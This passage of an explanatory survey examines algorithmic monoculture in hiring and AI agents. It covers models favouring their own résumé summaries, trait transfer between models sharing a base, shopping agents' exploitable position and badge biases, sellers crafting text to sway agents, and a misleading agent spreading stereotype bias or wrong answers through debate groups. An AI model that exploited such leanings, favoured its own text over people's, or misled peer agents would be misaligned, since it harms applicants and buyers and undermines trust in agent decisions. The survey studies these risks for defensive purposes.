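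Human decision-makers are not independent either. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two diagnostic models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. With only two of each, the comparison can't establish how doctors and models differ in general, but it shows that replacing people with a shared model need not increase homogenization overall, but may still shift it onto one group.

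### Why each firm adopts the shared ranking

Homogenization can also hurt the decision-makers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person. The shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own evaluator, but the two evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

An invented example shows how the better algorithm can leave both firms worse off. The pool has one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks them first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

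| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 40.6% if both had used their own evaluators. Society also loses, because the outstanding candidate goes unhired 20% of the time instead of 18.75%.

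The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the outstanding candidate only when the shared list wrongly ranked that candidate second, which happens 25% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm ranks the candidates independently. When the first firm passes over the outstanding candidate, the second firm ranks that candidate above the remaining rival 62.5% of the time, which gives it a 31.25% chance overall. The algorithm therefore raises the first firm's chance by 5 points but lowers the second firm's by 6.25.

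Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The firm hiring second must do better with an independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list, when both rankings are equally accurate. It must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because that leaves more good candidates.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it or keeping its own evaluator. If the rival kept its own evaluator too, it would be a weaker competitor, and the firm would do better. Both firms are therefore better off keeping their own evaluators than both using the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but they still end up worse off than if neither did.

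The paradox requires an algorithm that is only moderately better than the evaluators. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and second 25%, each firm would have a 42.5% chance of hiring that candidate, and both would gain from sharing the algorithm. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are also small. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, total quality can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another type of error, a firm can do better by copying its rival's list.

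Later work puts limits on the harm. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, cite a proof by Kleinberg and others that selfish choices in matching markets reduce total welfare by at most a factor of two. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a tight bound for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A factor of two could still mean losing half of total welfare, so how reassuring this is depends on how close real markets come to the bound. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that welfare can improve drastically when firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

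### Who gains and who loses in a large market

A model with two firms and three candidates leaves out most of what happens in a labor market, where people apply to many employers and choose among their offers. Peng and Garg (2023) model such a market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Each applicant has a true value v. All firms prefer applicants with higher values but see only estimates with random errors X. Under monoculture, all firms share the same estimate, v + X, while under what Peng and Garg call polyculture, each firm makes its own, v + X₁, v + X₂ and so on.

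In the basic model, every firm ends up with the same cutoff, and an applicant accepts the best offer available. An applicant therefore finds a job when

- under monoculture, v + X is above the cutoff
- under polyculture, v + the largest of X₁, …, X_m is above the cutoff

One of Peng and Garg's simulated markets has 25 firms and half as many jobs as applicants. Applicants' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Solving the formulas for this market gives a cutoff of 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture. The figures in the table follow from those cutoffs.

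| Applicant's percentile | Finds a job: monoculture | Finds a job: polyculture | Gets first choice: monoculture | Gets first choice: polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 90th | 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 44% |

Employers as a group do better under polyculture because they hire almost exactly the top half of applicants. With 25 separate estimates, nearly every applicant gets at least one very lucky score, so luck differs little between applicants and the best score tracks true value. Peng and Garg prove that selection improves as the number of firms grows, provided that extremely large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, adding firms adds no new information.

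Applicants as a group get jobs they like better under monoculture, because whoever clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their first choice. The 30th-percentile applicant clearly gains from monoculture. The 60th-percentile applicant faces a trade-off between a 60% chance of the best job under monoculture and near certainty of some job under polyculture. In further simulations, in which applicants tended to want the same firms, employers still did better under polyculture and applicants still got more-preferred jobs under monoculture.

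Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely, because every application gets the same estimate of the applicant. Under polyculture, each application is another chance at a lucky score. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, so polyculture may favor people who can afford to apply more.

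Real markets probably lie between these two cases. Language models from different developers make correlated errors, so employers who use different developers' models are not running independent evaluations and would lose part of polyculture's benefit.

### The moral dispute

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection becomes a serious moral concern when the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, repeat it across many decision-makers, because the person then loses a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. For example, a job applicant whom one employer rejects by mistake can apply elsewhere, but can be kept out of work if every employer makes the same mistake.

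Bommasani and colleagues explain the harm using the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that members of a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. People turned away by every employer, college or lender can't choose an occupation or develop their talents, and others may come to see them as inferior. On this account the harm has a threshold, because losing one job opportunity limits a person's freedom only a little, while losing all of them limits it a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues concede that some people must be rejected everywhere when there are more applicants than jobs, and that rejecting someone everywhere is sometimes justified.

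Peng and Garg's results challenge the idea that monoculture shuts more people out. If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes which applicants go without a job, but not how many.

This reply works better for jobs and college places than for loans. A lender can approve one more creditworthy applicant without turning away another, so if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, making their errors independent instead of identical reduces the share who can't borrow from 10% to 0.1%. Speech recognition is similar, because a system can understand one more person's voice without failing to understand someone else's.

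Even for jobs, the reply addresses only the complaint about numbers. In the table, an applicant at the 60th percentile has a 40% chance of getting nothing under monoculture because of a single random error that further applications cannot correct, compared with about 2% under polyculture. Being shut out this way is close to the arbitrary exclusion that Creel and Hellman object to. The same errors also give the 30th-percentile applicant a chance they would not have under polyculture. Someone who thinks jobs should go to the strongest candidates will see this as another mistake, while someone who cares about spreading opportunity may welcome it.

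A more accurate shared algorithm would reduce the number of arbitrary rejections. But anyone it still misjudged would be unable to get a different judgment elsewhere, so the moral objection would still apply, though to fewer people.

### Résumés written by the screening model

Favoritism is one way a shared system can make the same mistake everywhere it is used. If many employers screen résumés with one model that prefers text like its own, the same applicants lose out at every employer because of the writing tool they used. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured this preference and simulated its effect on shortlists.

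Xu and colleagues took 2,245 real résumés that job seekers wrote before chatbots were common. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The same model then saw its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose the one it judged stronger. The study measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's summary minus the share that went to the human one. After adjustment for features such as length and tone, the bias was 82% for GPT-4o, 79% for Llama 3.3 70B and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. A bias of 82% means the model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. All three models also chose their own summaries in cases where human raters preferred the human one.

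These results don't show whether a model favors its own text or model-written text in general, because each model compared its own summary only with the human one. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B compare their own summaries with one another's. Comparing the unadjusted results within a column cancels differences in how well the models write.

| Summaries compared | Wins for the first model's text when it judges | Wins for the first model's text when the other judges | Difference in points |
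|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31 |
| GPT-4o against Llama | 72.5% | 49.2% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.5% | −5.5 |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries even more often than DeepSeek did, so this pair shows no own-model preference. The two pairs with Llama do, but Llama's choices were split close to 50/50 in both, which could mean that it couldn't tell the summaries apart and mostly chose by their order. When Xu and colleagues used human ratings to adjust for quality, none of the three models had a statistically significant preference for its own text. Those estimates were very uncertain, though, with an interval for Llama against GPT-4o that ran from −22% to +47%.

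Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on shortlists by simulating 30 rounds of screening for each of 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, which came from five candidates. Each candidate had one version with the human summary and one with a summary by the screening model. An unbiased model would choose two of each version on average. Xu and colleagues report that the model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. No employer took part, and a real pool wouldn't contain every candidate twice.

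The simulation also included no résumés written with a different chatbot, so it can't show that one screening model's market share decides which applicants benefit. That would require the screener to favor its own text over a rival model's, and the evidence for that is mixed. There is much stronger evidence that people who write without a chatbot would be at a disadvantage whether the screener was GPT-4o, Llama or DeepSeek. Spreading employers across the three models would not protect these applicants, because each model preferred its own summaries to the human-written ones.

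Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring rounds could create "lock-in", in which applicants adopt the dominant model's style and strengthen its advantage, but they did not simulate this. Thejaswi and colleagues mathematically model a related process, in which writers gain clarity and approval by moving toward a shared model's style. Each writer ignores the value that their distinctiveness has for others, so they conform more than is best for the group, much as both firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model adopt the shared ranking. It is not yet known whether job applicants behave this way.

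Two remedies reduced the bias against human text. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary cut Llama's bias from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek's only from 72% to 60%. Taking a majority vote of the screener and two very small Llama models cut GPT-4o's from 82% to 30%. Much of the gain from voting could come from added noise. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would still have halved GPT-4o's bias to 41%, because the coins would sometimes outvote it. They would do so just as often when GPT-4o was right, so an employer would need to check that the panel still picks good candidates before adopting this remedy.

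## Whether agents built on one base model share exploitable preferences

A job applicant can benefit unknowingly from a screening model's preference for model-written summaries, but a sender who knew about the preference could exploit it deliberately. If thousands of companies ran shopping or hiring agents (language models that act on someone's behalf) built on the same base model, a single message that exploited one of that model's preferences might sway all the agents.

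This argument has four premises:

1. Descendants keep the base model's preferences.
2. Those preferences are stable and strong enough to change what an agent chooses.
3. A sender can find and use them.
4. Models of other lineages lack them, so a mixed population would be safer.

An exploitable preference is a stable leaning that a sender can use to change a model's choice without giving it a better reason. A preference for whatever product appears in the top row counts, but a preference for low prices doesn't, since a good shopper should respond to price.

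### Favorites that descendants keep

The most direct evidence that models inherit preferences from their base is the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues, in which light fine-tuning amplified the images that a Llama base already favored. In another version, the fine-tuning examples taught only the format of a metaphor and covered none of the five test topics. The tuned model still favored one image for four of the five, so these preferences probably came from pretraining.

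A sender can target one lineage only if the models in that lineage keep a preference that other lineages lack. Fortier and colleagues also collected metaphors from three base models, using a prompt that began like a helpful assistant's reply. The table compares these with the favorite metaphors of a Llama descendant that adopted none of the food metaphors in its tuning data, which included one per topic.

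| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 descendant | OLMo 3 base | Qwen3 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | river (48%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (20%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | map (34%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | photograph (46%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | window (13%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

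The descendant kept the base's favorite for time and doubt but changed it for the other three topics. All three bases favored the shadow for doubt, so the river, the favorite for time, was the only kept preference that the bases didn't all share. The bases differed only in degree on time, because the Llama base's answers also included a cluster of thieves.

Some of the changes may come from the prompts, since the descendant received a plain instruction and the base did not. The sample is also small, with five topics and one tuned base. A judge that favors text it finds probable might favor its own stock images, but Fortier and colleagues examined only which images the models write and did not ask them to judge metaphors.

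Other kinds of training seem to move preferences more easily. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 passages left most versions of Llama-3.2-1B less favorable to animal welfare than before, while most versions of Mistral-7B stayed at or slightly above their starting point. The two models differ in size as well as lineage, so the comparison can't show which made Mistral's preference more stable. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of 12 agent models, found that an item's source affected whether agents selected it, and that preference training could create or reduce this effect. A company that tunes a base model for its own purposes may therefore change the preferences a sender hopes to find.

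### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported another link between models with a common base. They prompted a teacher model to love an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model with the same base on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

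Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the explanation from Cloud's group. If the teacher's weights have moved a short distance from the starting weights it shares with the student, its outputs carry traces of that move. Training on those outputs shifts the student's weights in a similar direction, so the student picks up the teacher's trait along with the numbers. Models with unrelated weights would have no such common direction, and Cloud's group concluded that the effect requires a shared base.

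This shows that models descended from one base can pass traits to one another. The researchers planted the trait in the teacher, so the result is not evidence that descendants keep the base's own preferences. If several companies tuned agents on text from a sibling model, the agents could come to share a preference that the base never had, and nobody would see it by reading the training data.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes, vanished when they trained all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message. One Qwen student, trained on numbers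 from a wolf-loving teacher, named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, 19.9% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that LoRA causes subliminal learning. With the best learning rate chosen for each setup, tighter limits on how training could change the weights made the transfer stronger. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, but it needed far more data.

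Nief and colleagues' result about system prompts matters more for a population of agents than the dispute over LoRA does. Companies write their own system prompts, so a preference that appears in one company's agent may not appear in another's, even if both agents have the same weights.

Most attempts to pass a trait between models with different bases have failed or produced weak effects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that was good at counting letters and wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same base, Qwen3.6, gained 16.8 percentage points in counting accuracy from training on those answers, and 32.5 points in a better setup. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%,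 compared with 9.8% for the untrained Nemotron.

Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing a base model. They used very small models whose pretraining is public, so they could vary one factor at a time. For each condition, the table gives the share of students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among only those students.

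| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither (two Pythia models) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

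A trait passed on far more strongly between copies of one base than between copies of different bases, even when the bases began pretraining from identical weights. The gains in the Pythia experiments may also be larger than they would be in practice, since the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the students worse at language. In a second setup, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text, and pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. That method requires access to those probabilities, so it matters mainly for training within one company or with open models.

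### Leanings that change a purchase

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store to measure what shopping agents respond to. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. An agent bought one item for a typical person with no stated preferences. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, badges and number of reviews to separate the effect of each.

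They fitted a standard model of choice, in which product j has a utility U_j and the agent chooses it with probability

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

Adding b to one product's utility multiplies its odds of selection by e^b. For GPT-4.1, being in the first column rather than the fourth adds 1.122, which multiplies the odds by about 3 and would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 25%.

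The table shows the same calculation for several changes. Each starts with a product that the agent would choose 10% of the time. The last column is the average for a market split evenly among the three agents.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 21.7% |
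| Moves from the fourth column to the first | 7.6% | 25.4% | 7.9% | 13.6% |
| Moves from the fourth column to the second | 16.2% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

These leanings are easily strong enough to change choices, and some persist when the setting changes. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore it, and when they replaced the web page with a plain ranked list.

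These preferences are much less stable from one version of a model to the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. The two versions probably share a base model, in which case later training reversed the row preference. Related models also differ in basic competence. When one product differed from the rest only by a rating 0.1 points higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 16%.

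*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) studied 17 models and found that the least and most sensitive to changes in a product's attributes were both from the Claude family. These changes shifted choices by about 13% on average for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 31% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 7% for people.

The two shopping studies weakly suggest that related models share position preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the first product listed by 90 percentage points, and the larger GPT-4.1 favored the first column. Claude 3.5 Haiku penalized the first product by 35.4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavored the first column. But two matching pairs could easily be a coincidence, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the first position when Allouah and colleagues gave it a plain list. A proper test would run several models from each lineage in the same store.

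### What a sender can do with a leaning

Allouah and colleagues also let a seller compete for the agents' purchases. They recorded what each agent bought in 200 rounds, then picked one product and gave a second model a picture of the page, the product's features and every rival's sales. They told this model to rewrite the product's description without inventing features, then repeated the 200 rounds with the new description.

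Rewriting the product's text raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across eight kinds of product and three agents, only six of the 24 combinations had a significant gain, of between 9 and 23.6 points. A sender can therefore sometimes find text that works in a single attempt, without access to the agent's weights.

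The experiment doesn't show that the rewrites exploited a preference. A seller that may not invent features can still add real ones that the old description left out, which gives the buyer a better reason to buy. A rewrite by any model might also have helped, since models from several developers favor model-written product text. The experiment could separate these explanations by adding a rewrite from a model that has not seen the sales data and by showing the text written for one agent to the other two. If the gains were just as large with the other two, the seller would have found a preference the agents share instead of one specific to a single model.

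The badge raises a similar difficulty. The researchers assigned "Overall Pick" at random, so it carried no information about the product, but the agents couldn't know that, and following a store's recommendation is reasonable. The preference becomes exploitable if a seller can obtain or imitate the badge without deserving it. The preference for certain positions is more clearly exploitable, although the store controls position and sellers can usually get a better one only by paying.

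If agents shared a base model, it would be easier for a sender to find a message that exploits their preferences. If the base model has open weights, a sender can test thousands of messages on a private copy and send only the one that works best. How well that message works on deployed agents depends on how much each company's tuning and system prompt have changed its agent. Attacks that defeat one model's safeguards often work on related models too, but this is weaker evidence that related models share preferences, because later training can change preferences separately.

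### Five lineages instead of one

Suppose that a message has a 5% chance of swaying any one agent. If all agents have one lineage and react as one, the message has a 5% chance of swaying the majority. Now divide the population into five equal lineages that react independently. The message has to sway at least three of them, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

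This result depends almost entirely on the lineages being independent. If four of the five percentage points instead come from a preference shared by all lineages, the message has a 4% chance of appealing to that preference and swaying everyone. Otherwise, each lineage still has about a 1% chance of being swayed independently, and the chance that three or more are swayed is about 1 in 100,000. The majority is therefore swayed about 4% of the time, so dividing the population removes only a fifth of the risk.

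| Population | Majority swayed | At least one lineage swayed | Messages for an even chance of swaying the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 5% | 5% | 14 |
| Five independent lineages | 0.12% | 22.6% | about 600 |
| Five lineages, mostly shared taste | 4.0% | 8.9% | 17 |

The last column assumes that each new message is an independent attempt. Under that assumption, a sender needs 14 messages for an even chance of success against one lineage and about 600 against five independent lineages.

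The middle column is less favorable to diversity, because a population with five independent lineages is over four times as likely as one with a single lineage to contain some agents that the message sways. On average the message sways 5% of agents in every row, so mixing lineages replaces rare failures of the whole population with more frequent failures of part of it. This helps when the damage depends on swaying a majority, as in a vote among judges, but it helps little against a seller who would be satisfied with a fifth of the market.

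The example overstates both the safety of the mixed population and the vulnerability of the uniform one. A sender who knows which model reads a message can write a separate one for each lineage. This takes five searches instead of one, but no message has to work on three lineages at once. Agents built on one base model also don't all react the same way. The more their tuning and prompts differ, the less likely a single message is to sway most of them.

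The shopping results show both preferences specific to one model and preferences that the agents share. Moving a product to the first column raises its chance of selection from 10% to 25.4% if every buyer uses GPT-4.1, but only to 13.6% in an even mix of the three agents, because the other two are less likely to choose products in that column. The "Overall Pick" badge raises the chance to 28.9% in the same mix, which is more than it achieves with Claude or GPT-4.1 alone. A mixed market therefore weakens the effect of the column but not that of the badge. Other findings point to more shared preferences. The answer engines that Wu and colleagues built on three companies' models rewarded many of the same page features. A mix is more likely to dilute family favoritism, which fades as models become more distantly related.

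### Mixed groups in experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether one message changes the choices of agents built on different base models less often than those of agents built on the same model. The closest studies compare mixed and uniform groups of agents that talk to one another, and most measure accuracy.

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing preferences in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They set up groups of agents that reviewed code, screened résumés or assessed scientific papers. Each agent gave a score, saw the group's comments and scored again, for five rounds. In groups built on a single model, the agents' scores drew together, with the variance between them typically falling to half or less. The same problems persisted in groups that combined models from different developers.

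The hiring test resembles an attack by a sender. The researchers instructed one agent to favor candidates according to ethnic or gender stereotypes for two rounds, then removed the instruction. By then the other agents had adopted the bias, and it persisted. It also spread in groups where every evaluator was a different model. Because the bias came from a member of the group rather than an outside message, the result is better evidence of how agents influence one another than of their initial preferences.

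In the test on scientific papers, the agents assessed 1,950 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The gap between the best- and worst-scored research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas did well or badly whichever model the agents used. This suggests that several lineages share a preference, in which case mixing them would not make a population safer. But papers in some areas may be weaker, and the widening gap alone can't rule that out. Problems also persisted in mixed groups, but that finding doesn't show how much mixing reduced them. If mixing made a population only somewhat safer, that would still support a weak form of the fourth premise.

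Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found a large benefit from mixing different models. Three agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In some panels, the researchers instructed one agent to argue for a wrong answer. For questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly, they counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong.

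| Panel | Llama 3.1 70B, hard math | GPT-4.1, hard math | GPT-4.1, science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all honest | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| One model, one misleading agent | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Misleading agent, one honest agent replaced by gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Replacing an honest agent with a different model more than halved the damage in two of the three settings, but diversity may not be the reason. When no agent was misleading, the honest agents in the panel with gpt-oss-120b finished with 71% of the hard math answers right, against 42% for the all-Llama panel, so gpt-oss-120b may simply have been better at math. The three rows also cover different sets of questions, since each includes only those that its own honest agents got right at first. Only the Llama column mixes developers, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models.

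The result depended heavily on which model was added. When the researchers instead made gpt-oss-120b the misleading agent in an otherwise honest Llama panel, accuracy on the hard math problems fell to 22%. Adding a model from another lineage gives a group another possible source of bad influence.

Mixed groups also did better in comparisons that had little to do with persuasion. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that they produced more varied ideas than single-model groups. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups of eight agents beat the best single model by up to 14.28 points on a test of formal logic. The evidence on false claims is less clear. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of models affected how far false claims spread through a group, but it credits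 its improvements mainly to a method that adjusts how much agents trust one another, which also helped single-model groups.

Researchers could test this directly with the column comparison they use to measure family favoritism. They would tune a few agents for different jobs on each of several base models, search for messages that sway each agent, and show every message to every agent. After subtracting each message's general persuasiveness and each agent's general susceptibility, they could see how much more a message sways other agents built on the same base as its original target. If that difference is near zero, agents with the same base share no special weakness.

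### One fix for every agent

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether uniform systems are dangerous. In *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing, Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that when most computers run one system, a single flaw exposes most of them at once. They urged governments and companies to diversify. Defenders of uniformity replied that one system is easier to protect, because its maker has to find each flaw only once and can fix it for every user with one patch, while an organization that runs five systems has to keep track of flaws and patches for all five.

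The patch argument carries over well to agents that call a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can change every agent's behavior on the same day. Google's Gemini update did this, but it replaced one position bias with another, so any seller who had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again.

The argument is weaker for open base models, because correcting the base does not change the derivatives that companies have already tuned from it. Each company would have to retrain its own copy.

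Attempts to correct these preferences have had mixed results. *Source Preference in the Wild* reports that supplying missing information, or prompting agents to reconsider their assumptions about a source, reduced their source preference. In Allouah and colleagues' store, telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the position effect. When they also told the agents to prioritize price, the "Overall Pick" badge had much less effect, but some position bias remained.

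The benefit of uniformity depends on where the models' leanings come from. In the invented example with mostly shared taste, using five lineages instead of one reduces the chance of losing the majority only from 5% to 4%, but a fix for the shared taste would have to reach five models. If the lineages were independent, a fix would have to arrive before the sender found a working message, which would take about 14 attempts against one lineage and about 600 against five.
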